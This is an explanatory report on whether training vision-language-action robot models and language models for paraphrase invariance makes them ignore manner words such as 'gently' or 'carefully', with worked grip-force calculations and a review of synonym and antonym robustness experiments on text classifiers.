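# Does training for paraphrase invariance teach models to ignore manner constraints?

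## What are paraphrase training and manner constraints?

Paraphrase training is any training meant to make an AI model behave the same way when an instruction is reworded. Developers use it on robots and chat models because both can fail at a familiar request when it is phrased in unfamiliar words. For example, a robot that has learned to "put the glass on the shelf" should make the same movement when told to "place the glass on the shelf". If it is told to "gently put the glass on the shelf", the glass should end up in the same spot, but the arm should approach more softly and set it down with less force. The three instructions differ by only a word or so, and a developer who pairs all of them with one recorded movement may teach the robot that "gently" makes no difference.

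### What to do and how to do it

A manner constraint is the part of an instruction that concerns how to do a task, rather than what to do. A paraphrase is a rewording that leaves the requested behavior the same, including its manner. So "place the glass on the shelf" is a paraphrase of "put the glass on the shelf", but "gently put the glass on the shelf" is not. Much of the research literature defines paraphrase more loosely, and the difference matters to the question in this report.

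Manner constraints come in roughly four kinds.

| Kind | What it governs | Example for a robot | Example for a chat model or software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | How hard to act on something | "Gently put the glass on the shelf" | "Shut the server down gracefully" (let running jobs finish first) |
| Speed | How fast to go | "Pour the tea slowly" | "Download these pages slowly, one per second" |
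| Caution | How much risk to run before stopping or asking | "Carry the pan cautiously, and stop if anyone comes near" | "Clean up the database, but ask before deleting anything" |
| Care | How much attention to give to precision | "Carefully line the books up with the edge" | "Check every figure in this table carefully" |

A single English word can cover several of these kinds. "Carefully" can mean slowly, lightly, with attention to the risks or with precision, and a speaker often means more than one of these at once.

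Linguists have long drawn a similar distinction in verb meaning, between the manner of an action and its result. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, looked for both in BridgeV2, a set of real robot recordings with free-form instructions. They trained classifiers to predict the verb in the instructions for 27,271 recordings, using the first and last camera frames, the movement of the arm, or both. The frames added 0.282 bits of information about the verb beyond the movement, and the movement added 0.059 bits beyond the frames. So the outcome carries more of a verb's meaning, but part of that meaning shows only in the motion. The study didn't cover adverbs such as "gently", which presumably depend more on motion, since photographs taken before and after a glass is put down don't show how softly it landed. *Lost in Reconstruction* also notes that existing robot models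 use language mainly to identify an object and its destination.

### How a robot learns from instructions

The robots in this report run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Developers usually start from a model that already handles images and text, then train it further on robot data. OpenVLA, for example, is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model whose output tokens stand for arm movements.

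The robot data consist of demonstrations. A demonstration is a recorded example of a robot doing a task, often with a person steering the arm, and it serves as the target in training. At each moment of the recording the model receives the camera image *o* and the instruction *ℓ* and predicts an action. It then incurs a cost *c* that grows with the distance between its prediction and the recorded action *a*. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, write the standard objective as an average over the set of demonstrations *D*, with *f* for the model:

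L_action = average over (o, ℓ, a) in D of c( f(o, ℓ), a )

The instruction in this formula is usually a fixed string. A team typically records dozens of runs of one task before moving on to the next, and all of them get the same label because the text names the task, not the individual run. LIBERO, the standard simulation benchmark for VLAs, is an extreme case. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the final training of each released OpenVLA checkpoint for LIBERO used exactly ten instructions, one per task, and that evaluators then test the checkpoint on the same ten strings, character for character. In the version of LIBERO's "Goal" suite used in *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026), 428 demonstrations share ten sentences. Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*,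 say that many other robot datasets have the same weakness, and suspect that it makes robots oversensitive to wording.

Training with one sentence per task does little to teach a model which words matter. If there are ten tasks, any feature that distinguishes the ten sentences is enough to identify the task. A second gap gets less attention. If nobody recorded both a gentle and an ordinary version of the same task, the data don't show what "gently" should change.

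### Why developers want invariance

Invariance means giving the same output when the input changes in a given way. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how far VLAs fall short of it. Kim and colleagues built the test by rewording the ten instructions of the Goal suite without changing the scene. All ten tasks start from the same scene, with a bowl, stove, cabinet and wine bottle in view, so the robot can identify its task only from the instruction.

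They varied the wording along two axes, object and action. They changed the object by renaming it ("the stove" becomes "the cooktop" or "the range") or adding a descriptor ("the gas stove"). They changed the action by swapping the verb, inserting an adverb, restructuring the sentence ("go to the stove and turn it on") or making the request indirect, sometimes just a hint such as "the stove is still off". The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and checked the rewordings, then combined object changes with action changes and checked the combinations. The resulting 4,092 instructions fall into 43 categories, and none of the instructions appears in training.

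All seven VLA configurations that Kim and colleagues tested did much worse on the new wordings. They ranged from 0.6 to 7.5 billion parameters and came from four architecture families. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 lost the least, falling 22.8 percentage points from 98.8 percent success to 76.0. VLA-Adapter fell 51.9 points, from 98.2 percent to 46.3. Training on more tasks did not help OpenVLA, which lost about as much when trained on all four LIBERO suites as when trained on the Goal suite alone.

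Replacing an object's name with a synonym lowered success the most, by 19.8 to 51.0 percentage points depending on the model. Indirect requests had the next largest effect. Average success was about 48 percent for questions and hints, compared with 82.7 percent for instructions that kept the action phrase intact, and it fell to about 30 percent when a hint also renamed the object. In 80 to 96 percent of failures, the robot's arm took a path far from any successful one, which suggests that it had started a different task. Kim and colleagues attribute much of this to the training text, in which a stove is always called "the stove".

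Inserting only an adverb did far less harm, and average success stayed at 90.8 percent. But these adverbs are manner words. The prompt for this category instructs the language model to add single words such as "carefully, gently, slowly", and the paper's opening illustration rewords "Turn on the stove" as "Carefully turn on the stove". About 400 of the 4,092 instructions contain such an addition. Fifteen human annotators judged whether each instruction in a sample of 205 from the whole benchmark would bring about "the same successful behavior" as the original. A majority agreed that 204 would.

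This is defensible for Kim and colleagues' purpose. A robot that can no longer find the stove because someone said "carefully" has a real fault, and the test detects it. But the score records only whether the robot completed the task, so a robot that turns the knob exactly as before, with no extra care, gets full marks. On the stricter definition of a paraphrase, about a tenth of the benchmark's instructions add a new constraint, and the scoring doesn't reward a robot for obeying it. Kim and colleagues used these sentences only for testing, so they have not taught any robot to ignore "carefully". The benchmark does show that careful researchers, with human checks, can count manner words as harmless variation.

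Wording also affected performance too much in other tests. When Li, Tan and colleagues gave OpenVLA a single paraphrase for a whole attempt at a task, on another LIBERO suite, its success rate fell from 85.6 percent to 47.6 percent. The evidence from physical robots is more limited. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) varied the phrasing between attempts on a physical Franka arm and noticed that the performance of two well-known VLAs, π0 and π0.5, varied with the wording, but they give no figure.

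Language models have the same trouble. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reviews earlier experiments, one of which found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between formats of the same prompt that differed only in details like spacing and capital letters. For Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, accuracy differed by 45 points between the best and worst wordings of a prompt. These models are old, and the gaps may be smaller today. But the larger model in that family was no less sensitive to wording than the smaller one, so Sadrieh does not expect scale alone to solve the problem.

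Developers could handle rewording when the model is in use instead of in training, but two ways of doing this have drawbacks. Li, Tan and colleagues tested one on OpenVLA, giving the model three paraphrases at every step and carrying out whichever of the three resulting actions was closest to the others. Success stayed 32.4 points below what the original instruction achieved. Comparing actions this way helps when errors are random, but here the paraphrases shared a bias because the model had learned from only one phrasing. Another option is to have a language model first translate each request into familiar words, but Arora and colleagues note that this takes seconds per instruction.

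### Three forms of paraphrase training

The simplest form is paraphrase augmentation, which adds reworded instructions to the data and keeps the original target behavior. If *P(ℓ)* is the set of wordings for instruction *ℓ*, the original among them, the objective becomes

L_aug = average over (o, ℓ, a) in D and ℓ′ in P(ℓ) of c( f(o, ℓ′), a )

This objective differs from the standard one only in using a paraphrase, *ℓ′*, in place of the original instruction *ℓ*. The action *a* stays the same, so the model is trained to produce the movement recorded for the original instruction, whatever wording it receives. The same method works for a chat model, with a prompt in place of the image and instruction and a reference answer in place of the action.

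Augmentation needs no new robot recordings. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, describe it as an expansion "solely in language space", with observations and actions left fixed. They use it to train a separate model that checks whether an action fits an instruction. *CoTinyVLA* (2026), which trains a small VLA, uses 20 paraphrases for each of 40 instructions. At every training example, it substitutes a paraphrase with probability 0.8 and otherwise keeps the original wording so that the model still knows it. Kuramshin and colleagues show a vision-language model the first camera frame along with the instruction, so that its paraphrase can refer to where things are.

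The result then depends on what goes into *P(ℓ)*, and in practice a prompt to a language model determines that. The prompt published by Arora and colleagues requires "exactly the same action on exactly the same objects and locations" and forbids any change to an object, location, count or step, but it does not explicitly forbid changes to manner. A gentle placement is arguably not "exactly the same action" as an ordinary one, and a language model might well interpret the prompt that way. However, the prompt also invites "extra harmless context" and leaves the language model to judge whether "carefully" is harmless.

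A consistency loss works on the outputs instead. It is a training penalty on differences between a model's outputs for two inputs treated as equivalent. In the version that Sadrieh tests, known as PPCL, the model answers the same question under two wordings *x* and *x′*, and the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) between the two resulting probability distributions over words, each averaged over the length of the answer:

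L = L_task + λ · JS( p(· | x), p(· | x′) )

Here *L_task* is the ordinary training loss and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Unlike augmentation, the penalty does not depend on a correct answer, so two identical wrong answers incur no penalty. If *x* is "put the glass on the shelf" and *x′* is "gently put the glass on the shelf", the model is penalized for the very difference that a user would want to see. Sadrieh guards against one version of this mistake by pairing only wordings that have the same expected answer in the data. However, the gentle and ordinary requests can still be paired if the data give them the same target. Robot developers have begun to use the method too, and Arora and colleagues cite a VLA called RoVLA that adds consistency constraints across rephrasings.

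Contrastive alignment acts earlier, on the model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers it converts an input into before producing an output. The training moves the representations of paraphrases closer together and those of different requests further apart. CoIN, the method Sadrieh tests for language models, does this with small groups. Each group contains one example in two wordings, which should end up close together, and a different example in two wordings, which should end up far from the first. One of the second example's wordings uses the first example's template, so the model cannot succeed by matching surface form.

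Xu and colleagues do something similar in VLAs. They pull the representation of an action toward the representation of its instruction and count all instructions with the same task number as matches. They note that alignment rewards a model for ignoring surface variation, "while action prediction requires *sensitivity* to physical detail", so they split the representation in two. One part carries the intention and is aligned with the instruction, while the other carries details such as timing and motor control and is left out of the alignment. This protects the information needed to carry out a movement, but it does not by itself connect the word "slowly" to a slower movement, because the alignment still groups instructions by task.

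Representations may not be the right place to intervene. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) gave VLAs the same images with original and reworded instructions, and found that the models' internal features already largely matched. They attribute the failure to a later stage, when the model turns those features into an action.

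The CoBoVLA system of Arora and colleagues takes the idea furthest. Its text encoder turns each instruction into a code, a short string of discrete symbols, and is trained to give paraphrases the same code. The part of the system that moves the arm receives this code instead of the words, so it cannot act on any distinction the code leaves out. CoBoVLA reached 81.1 percent on LIBERO-Para, the highest reported result as of November 2026.

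### The question

Over-invariance, the opposite fault to brittleness, means giving the same output when a change in the input calls for a different one. A robot is over-invariant to the word "gently" if it puts a glass down equally hard whether or not the instruction includes that word. This behavior alone would not show that paraphrase training caused the fault, since the robot may never have learned the word.

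To assign blame, an experimenter needs a matched control, a model trained with the same data, steps and settings except for the one thing under test. Li, Tan and colleagues used one in their own work on paraphrases: they gave two copies of OpenVLA the same further training on the same demonstrations, one with reworded instructions and one with the originals. For manner words the comparison would go like this. Choose a physical measure such as the peak force when the glass touches the shelf, and average it over many attempts. The effect of "gently" on a model *f* is then

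E(f) = force( f, "put the glass on the shelf" ) − force( f, "gently put the glass on the shelf" )

A positive *E* means the word made the robot gentler. Paraphrase training weakens the manner constraint if *E* is smaller for the model trained on paraphrases than for its matched control. For a chat model or software agent, the measure would be different, such as how often it asks before deleting a file.

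The comparison must also account for success. A model that can handle only one phrasing may fail when the extra word is added, drifting toward the wrong object and never touching the shelf. It would be an error to count this large change in behavior as obedience. Counting only attempts that put the glass on the shelf removes the crudest version of this error, provided the experimenter also reports how many attempts each model completed.

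An easier test that appears often in this literature is the wrong-instruction probe, which gives a policy (the model that chooses the robot's actions) the instruction for another task in the same scene. If the robot carries on with the original task, it was not using the instruction. The probe can't show whether a policy follows manner constraints, because a robot could distinguish "put the glass on the shelf" from "open the drawer" every time and still ignore "gently". No published study appears to have trained matched models with and without paraphrases and then measured how well they follow manner words, so for now the evidence is indirect.

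## How could paraphrase training erase manner words?

A robot policy learns how a word should affect its movements from demonstrations whose instructions contain that word. Paraphrase augmentation changes the instructions but keeps the movements, so a careless rewording can add "gently" to the instruction for a movement that was not gentle, or remove it from the instruction for one that was. The rewriter, usually a language model, can swap one manner word for another, delete one or insert one. These errors have very different effects on training, as a small calculation shows.

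### A model that predicts grip force

Suppose people steer a robot to pick up the same bottle many times. In half of the demonstrations, the instruction is "gently pick up the bottle" and the gripper squeezes with 4 newtons (N). In the other half, it is "firmly pick up the bottle" and the gripper squeezes with 32 N. All the forces in this example are illustrative. The camera image is the same every time, so a model trained on these demonstrations can predict the force only from the words.

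The model predicts a force, and its cost is the square of its error. If demonstrations with forces a₁, …, aₙ share one instruction, the model must give a single prediction *m* for all of them, at an average cost of

C(m) = [ (m − a₁)² + … + (m − aₙ)² ] / n

The slope of this loss is 2(m − ā), where ā is the mean of the forces. It is zero only at m = ā, so the model learns the mean force of the demonstrations that carry a given instruction. With clean data it predicts 4 N for "gently" and 32 N for "firmly", a gap of 28 N. Variation among operators doesn't change these predictions if the averages stay the same. For example, if the gentle grips range from 2 to 6 N but average 4 N, the model still predicts 4 N. Errors in the words can shift the predictions, because they change which demonstrations go into each average.

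### Swapping

Let the rewriter treat the two adverbs as interchangeable. With probability *p* it discards the original adverb and picks either one at random. Half of those picks restore the original, so a share p/2 of each group ends up under the wrong word:

"gently": (1 − p/2) · 4 + (p/2) · 32 = 4 + 14p

"firmly": (1 − p/2) · 32 + (p/2) · 4 = 32 − 14p

The gap is now 28(1 − p). At p = 0.2 the model predicts 6.8 N and 29.2 N. At p = 1 it predicts 18 N for both words.

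A competent language model would rarely confuse "gently" with "firmly". Subtler swaps, such as "carefully" for "gently", are easier to imagine, and some involve no adverb. The verb substitutions in *CoTinyVLA* include "grab" for "pick up", which suggests a quicker and rougher movement to many people. The same arithmetic applies to these swaps, though the gap between the words is smaller to begin with.

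Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) credits the result for mislabeled groups to a 1973 paper by Aigner. Mislabeling turns each group into a mixture, and the two mixtures differ less than the pure groups did. More data does not help, because the errors come from the labeling process rather than from sampling. A developer who asks the same rewriter for fifty rewordings instead of five still gets a gap of 28(1 − p).

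Farahat also points out that the damage depends on the share of demonstrations in a group that are mislabeled, which can be large even when the rewriter rarely errs. The example doesn't show this because its groups are equal in size. Suppose instead that there are 100 gentle and 900 firm demonstrations, with p = 0.2 as before. The rewriter moves 10 gentle demonstrations to "firmly" and 90 firm ones to "gently". The prediction for "firmly" stays close to 32 N, at 31.7 N. But "gently" now covers 90 demonstrations at 4 N and 90 at 32 N, so its prediction rises to 18 N. If requests for gentleness are rarer than ordinary ones in robot data, as seems likely, these errors will affect them most.

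Noisy inputs can shrink the range of even a large neural network's predictions. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, tested this on a simple numerical problem from the statistics of astronomy. Ting added random errors to *x* and trained a network with over 4,000 parameters to learn y = 2x. When the errors were as large as the natural spread of *x*, the predictions covered about half of their proper range, as the formula for a straight-line fit predicts. Penalizing large weights, a common remedy for overfitting, did not help. Words are not noisy numbers, but in both cases the cause is an input that does not reliably match its target.

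If "gently" is an unreliable sign in the training data, the network's shrunken prediction of 6.8 N is in a sense correct, because it is the best guess at what the operator did. The shrinkage becomes a problem later, when a user says "gently" and means it.

Some VLAs don't predict an average. OpenVLA chooses among discrete tokens, and other policies sample an action from a learned distribution. In the balanced example with p = 0.2, such a model would learn to give 4 N a 90% probability and 32 N a 10% probability when the instruction says "gently". If it samples from that distribution, it will occasionally crush a bottle. If it always takes the most probable output, it will grip at 4 N every time until the wrong demonstrations outnumber the right ones. The smooth decline in the formula therefore applies to models trained with squared error, while other models may show occasional violent failures,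 or no failure at all up to some threshold.

### Deleting

Now suppose the rewriter sometimes drops the adverb, so that "gently pick up the bottle" becomes "pick up the bottle". Every instruction that still contains "gently" is paired with a gentle demonstration, and every one that still contains "firmly" is paired with a firm one, so the model still predicts 4 N for "gently" and 32 N for "firmly". The prediction changes only for the bare instruction, which previously had no demonstrations and now has equal numbers of gentle and firm ones. The model predicts their average, 18 N.

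Deleting manner words from most training examples would do less harm than one might expect. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* includes a prompt that requires all rephrased instructions to "avoid adverbs". If a developer used such a prompt on a policy's training data and substituted rewordings four times in five, the rate in *CoTinyVLA*, "gently" would survive in a fifth of the gentle examples. The model would have fewer examples from which to learn the word, but none would pair it with the wrong force. The model would have no evidence about the word only if the rewriter removed every "gently".

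Deleting adverbs does cause a problem for people who say nothing about manner. If most of the deleted adverbs were "gently", the robot's grip force for an instruction with no adverb would drift toward 4 N, and it might drop heavy bottles when nobody had asked for a light touch.

### Inserting

Add some ordinary demonstrations to the data, with the instruction "pick up the bottle" and a force of 18 N. The rewriter now decorates some of them with "gently", perhaps to make the phrasing more varied, while the recorded force stays at 18 N. If it does this to as many ordinary demonstrations as there are true gentle ones, the prediction for "gently" becomes

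(4 + 18) / 2 = 11 N

As with swapping, a low error rate can greatly weaken a manner word's effect when true examples are scarce. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary demonstrations with a grip of 18 N and 20 gentle ones with a grip of 4 N. A rewriter that adds "gently" to only 5 percent of the ordinary ones creates 50 false examples. The predicted grip for "gently" is then the average, (20 · 4 + 50 · 18) / 70 = 14 N, which is only 4 N below the ordinary grip instead of 14 N below it.

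In the extreme case, the data contains no gentle demonstrations, so the rewriter added every "gently", and the model learns the same 18 N for it as for the bare instruction. This is probably the most realistic case for robots today. The ten sentences of LIBERO's Goal suite contain no adverbs of manner, so a rewriter has none to swap or delete, but it can easily add some. The LIBERO-Para sentences that begin with "carefully" would have this effect if someone paired them with the original demonstrations for training.

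Some rewriting prompts ask for additions. *AIR-VLA* (2026), which deals with flying robots that handle objects, uses a language model to add new wordings to the training set. The stated aim is to retain the complete meaning of the action, but the prompt asks the model to replace the action description and "add additional semantic scene information", and it does not mention force, speed or care. This doesn't show that the rewritten instructions contain false manner words, only that the prompt does nothing to discourage them.

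Showing the rewriter the camera image, as Kuramshin and colleagues do, would not solve the problem. A rewriter given an image of a wine glass may well add "carefully", and the operator may have handled the glass with more care than a bottle. But the policy also receives the image, so it should learn from the word how a careful grip differs from an ordinary grip on the same glass. Inserting "carefully" labels an ordinary grip as a careful one.

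### Penalizing different outputs

A consistency loss makes deletion more harmful. Keep the ordinary demonstrations at 18 N and the gentle ones at 4 N, each with its correct instruction. Suppose that the rewriter drops "gently" from a sentence, and that the developer then treats the two versions as equivalent and penalizes any difference between the model's outputs. Write *g* for the force the model predicts for "gently pick up the bottle" and *b* for its prediction for the bare instruction. With equal numbers of both, training minimizes

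(g − 4)² + (b − 18)² + λ(g − b)²

Setting the slopes with respect to *g* and *b* to zero gives two conditions:

(g − 4) + λ(g − b) = 0

(b − 18) − λ(g − b) = 0

Adding them gives g + b = 22, so the two predictions always average 11 N. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gap between them:

b − g = 14 / (1 + 2λ)

Without the penalty (λ = 0), the gap is the full 14 N. At λ = 1 it is 4.7 N, with predictions of 8.7 N and 13.3 N. At λ = 10 it is 0.7 N, so "gently" has almost no effect, even though every demonstration is still labeled correctly. The penalty also makes the ordinary grip less accurate by pulling it toward the gentle one. The result is the same whether the rewriter deleted "gently" from one sentence or inserted it into the other, since both errors produce the same pair.

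The losses developers actually use compare probability distributions or internal representations, so the exact formula will not carry over, but they will pull the model in the same direction. It is less clear how strong that pull is in practice. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA on paraphrases and found that adding a consistency term made no measurable difference beyond augmentation, though they did not measure manner.

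In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) urge developers to train language models for consistency across related inputs. They insist on keeping the ordinary loss alongside the consistency term, because consistency alone has trivial solutions, such as 0 N for every instruction in the grip example. They also concede that nobody yet knows when such training improves robustness and when it "induces harmful rigidity".

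Besides invariance, Pres and colleagues discuss equivariance, in which a given change to the input should produce a corresponding change in the output. Equivariance suits "gently" better, because adding the word should change the output, but the developer in the example has applied an invariance penalty.

### When the paraphrases are correct

If the rewriter makes no mistakes, paraphrase training doesn't push the model to ignore manner words. "Softly pick up the bottle" and "pick up the bottle with a light touch" both inherit the 4 N demonstrations, so the model learns 4 N for each. A consistency penalty between them doesn't conflict with this, because their targets already agree. Correct paraphrases could even help the model follow manner constraints, since a model trained only on "gently" may not respond correctly to "a light touch".

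That is the ideal case, in which the model learns a separate average for each meaning. A real network has to generalize from a limited set of sentences, and it might generalize too far. *CoTinyVLA* varies politeness as well as verbs and objects, so the same movement appears with "could you", "would you mind" and "I'd like". A network could learn from this to ignore polite openings. It could also learn to ignore everything except the verb and the object, which would fit those data equally well but make it ignore "gently" too.

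Training corrects the broader conclusion only if that conclusion leads to errors. In the bottle example it would, because treating the gentle and firm demonstrations alike increases the squared error. In a dataset with few or no such contrasts, the increase is small or zero. The danger from correct paraphrases should therefore be greatest where manner is rare in the data, though this is a conjecture about how networks generalize and can't be derived from the loss. The closest measurements come from text classifiers trained to be robust to synonym substitution.

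### When manner never varies

A robot may also be indifferent to "gently" when nobody has paraphrased anything. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain a broader form of this indifference. People often collect robot data by repeating one task in one scene, so the camera image gives the instruction away. If *v* is the image, *ℓ* the instruction and *a* the action, then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

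The left side is how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other once the image is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction remains given the image. If the image determines the instruction, both sides are zero, and the model does no worse in training if it ignores the instruction.

Lian and colleagues checked this by training a VLA without instructions. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, where each scene belongs to one task, it still succeeded in 90.2 percent of attempts, compared with 97.8 percent for a model that received instructions. On the Goal suite, where one scene serves several tasks, the success rates were 9.8 and 97.4 percent, respectively.

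The same inequality applies to manner if we replace the whole instruction *ℓ* with the manner word alone and treat both the task and the image as known. In the Goal suite, no manner word varies within a task, so the right side is zero. The model's response to "gently" then depends on what it retains from its earlier training on text and images.

This is different from inserting, though both can produce a robot that grips at 18 N whether or not it is told "gently". Without insertions, the data provide no information about "gently". With them, the data include examples that pair "gently" with an ordinary grip, and training pushes the model toward that grip. Insertions could therefore remove any useful association between "gently" and softer movement left by earlier training.

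A model may also still represent a word internally when its behavior doesn't reflect it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports tests of five VLAs with missing and incorrect prompts. On tasks where the scene made the goal plain, behavior often changed little. Yet a simple classifier could identify the category of prompt from the models' late layers with over 99 percent accuracy. "Erase" may therefore be too strong for some failures, in which the model still represents the instruction but does not act on it.

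### What training has no reason to keep

These cases are instances of a more general weakness. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied image classifiers and found that they respond too little to some changes that matter, as well as too much to some that don't. They trace part of the problem to cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing among categories. Their argument uses a network that preserves all the information in its input *x*, and splits its final features into those that determine the classification, z_s, and the rest, z_n. The information about the correct label *y* then divides as follows:

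I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Ordinary training increases the first term. Once z_s is enough to predict every label in the training data, the second term is zero, and adding more cues to z_s does not lower the loss, even if a person might find those cues relevant.

Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, with its position revealing which digit the image showed. A standard network learned the training set without error, but without the pixel it misclassified 73.8 percent of the digits, although they were still visible. An extra loss term that discouraged the network from leaving label information in the unused features lowered the error of one architecture from 57.1 to 34.7 percent.

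A manner word can be in the same position as the digit. If every gentle demonstration involves a wine glass and every firm one a jar, the model can predict the force from the object alone, so the word is redundant. The robot may then squeeze a jar with 32 N even when someone asks it to be gentle. The theory implies only that the loss does not prevent this, not that it must happen.

Paraphrase training adds something to this neglect, because the developer also chooses which differences the model should disregard. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, give the most precise account of what that choice does. They consider training without labels, in which a model sees two versions of the same image and learns to represent them alike. They call whatever stays fixed between the versions content, *c*,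 and whatever may change style, *s*. For an encoder *g* and a pair of versions x and x̃, their main theorem concerns the objective

L = average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term penalizes differences within a pair. The second rewards spread-out representations (*H* is their entropy), so the model cannot succeed by giving every image the same representation. When the loss is at its minimum, the representation contains all the content and depends on nothing else, because any dependence on style would sometimes make the two versions differ, and dropping any content would make the representations less spread out than they could be.

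The theorem needs strong assumptions. Content and style must be continuous quantities with a positive density almost everywhere, and a smooth, reversible process must turn them into the observed data. Content must stay exactly the same within each pair, while every style variable must have some chance of changing to any value in a range around its current one. The representation must have as many dimensions as there are content variables, and the result holds only with unlimited data and a training loss minimized exactly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that several of these conditions fail in practice.

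Their experiments nevertheless follow the pattern. They trained encoders on computer-generated images of objects and tried to predict properties of each scene from the representations. When the paired images differed by cropping, the representations predicted background color almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.00 (1 is perfect prediction, 0 is none). When the pairs differed by color distortion, R² fell to 0.01. Background color was content in the first case and style in the second, although the original images were the same. The researchers warn that this deserves particular attention in safety-critical uses such as medical imaging.

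By the same logic, a developer who pairs "gently put the glass on the shelf" with "put the glass on the shelf" makes gentleness a matter of style. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to images paired with captions, under similar assumptions. They prove that a property drops out of the learned representation if the captions always omit it (like deleting) or sometimes alter it at random (like swapping). In tests on real photographs, a property missing from the captions became hard to recover even from the representation of the image, although it was visible in the image itself. It could remain partly predictable if it was correlated with something the captions did mention.

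In von Kügelgen and colleagues' result, any positive chance that a style variable changes is enough to remove it completely, whereas occasional swaps in the grip example only narrow the gap. This is because their objective contains no task for which style is useful. A robot policy also has to match recorded actions, so where gentle and ordinary demonstrations differ, ignoring the manner word increases its error. That added error keeps the gap, 14/(1 + 2λ), above zero for any finite λ. In a dataset where every grip is 18 N, ignoring the word adds no error.

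## Has robustness to synonyms made classifiers miss changes of meaning?

Nobody appears to have tested whether paraphrase training makes models ignore manner constraints, but a similar experiment has been done with antonyms. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained text classifiers to keep their answer when a word was replaced by a synonym, then checked whether the answer still changed when a word was replaced by an antonym. It changed less often than before under one training method, while the harm was small or absent under another. The result is dated, since the classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, small language models from the late 2010s.

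### The synonym experiment

The models learned two main tasks. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false or leaves it open. In the other task, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Both tasks compare two sentences, so reversing the meaning of one word in either sentence usually changes the right answer.

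Chen and colleagues tested the models with two automated attacks, which search for edits that cause an error. The synonym attack can replace any number of words, starting with those that most influence the model, and succeeds if the answer changes. The antonym attack replaces one word with an opposite from the dictionary database WordNet and succeeds if the answer stays the same. In one case, the antonym attack replaced "difference" with "sameness" in "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" BERT still classified the edited question as a duplicate of one about the main difference between the two, and its confidence rose from 92.2 to 97.6 percent.

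The researchers used SAFER to make the models robust to synonyms. SAFER randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training and keeps the original label, so it is a word-by-word form of paraphrase augmentation. The researchers also trained the same models on the unaltered sentences for comparison.

On the inference task, SAFER cut successful synonym attacks on RoBERTa from about 31 to 10 percent, but successful antonym attacks rose from 56 to 67 percent. For BERT, synonym attacks fell from about 37 to 11 percent and antonym attacks rose from 57 to 63 percent. Accuracy on ordinary sentences barely changed for BERT (84.0 to 83.8 percent) and fell slightly for RoBERTa (87.7 to 86.2 percent). A developer who tested only accuracy and synonym attacks would therefore have missed the increased vulnerability to antonym attacks.

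Antonym attacks already succeeded more than half the time against models without robustness training, so SAFER worsened a fault that mostly existed already. The rates also overstate how often a model would miss an antonym in normal use, because the attack searches for a word that works and because some antonyms leave the right answer unchanged. In an example from Chen and colleagues, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still implies that some outdoor activity is a good idea when "great" is changed to "bad". The overstatement affects the baseline and the SAFER models alike, so it casts less doubt on the increase than on the absolute rates.

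When the edit added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym, SAFER made the models worse at detecting the change on the Quora task, but there was no significant trade-off on the inference task.

### A method with a smaller cost

Chen and colleagues also tested A2T, a more traditional kind of adversarial training that queries the model to find substitutions that fool it. SAFER instead chooses substitutions at random. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after each kind of training.

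| Task and model | Synonym attacks: ordinary training | SAFER | A2T | Antonym attacks: ordinary training | SAFER | A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | 36.6 | 10.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 63.3 | 56.5 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 30.9 | 10.0 | 19.8 | 55.9 | 67.2 | 56.8 |
| Quora, BERT | 21.2 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 44.9 | 50.1 | 36.3 |
| Quora, RoBERTa | 18.9 | 4.9 | 13.0 | 40.5 | 46.1 | 42.4 |

A2T cut synonym errors by about a third or more in every row. Antonym errors rose by one or two points for RoBERTa and fell for BERT, by almost nine points on the Quora task. The A2T figures seem to come from single runs, so the smallest differences may be noise. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's general conclusion that more robustness to synonyms means more vulnerability to antonyms.

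On the inference task, A2T gave RoBERTa about half as much protection against synonyms as SAFER did. If harm grew in proportion to protection, antonym errors would have risen by about 6 points, but they rose by 1. A2T's weaker protection could still explain its smaller harm if the harm begins only once a model is very robust, because A2T never produced a model that robust. The experiment doesn't settle whether such a threshold exists.

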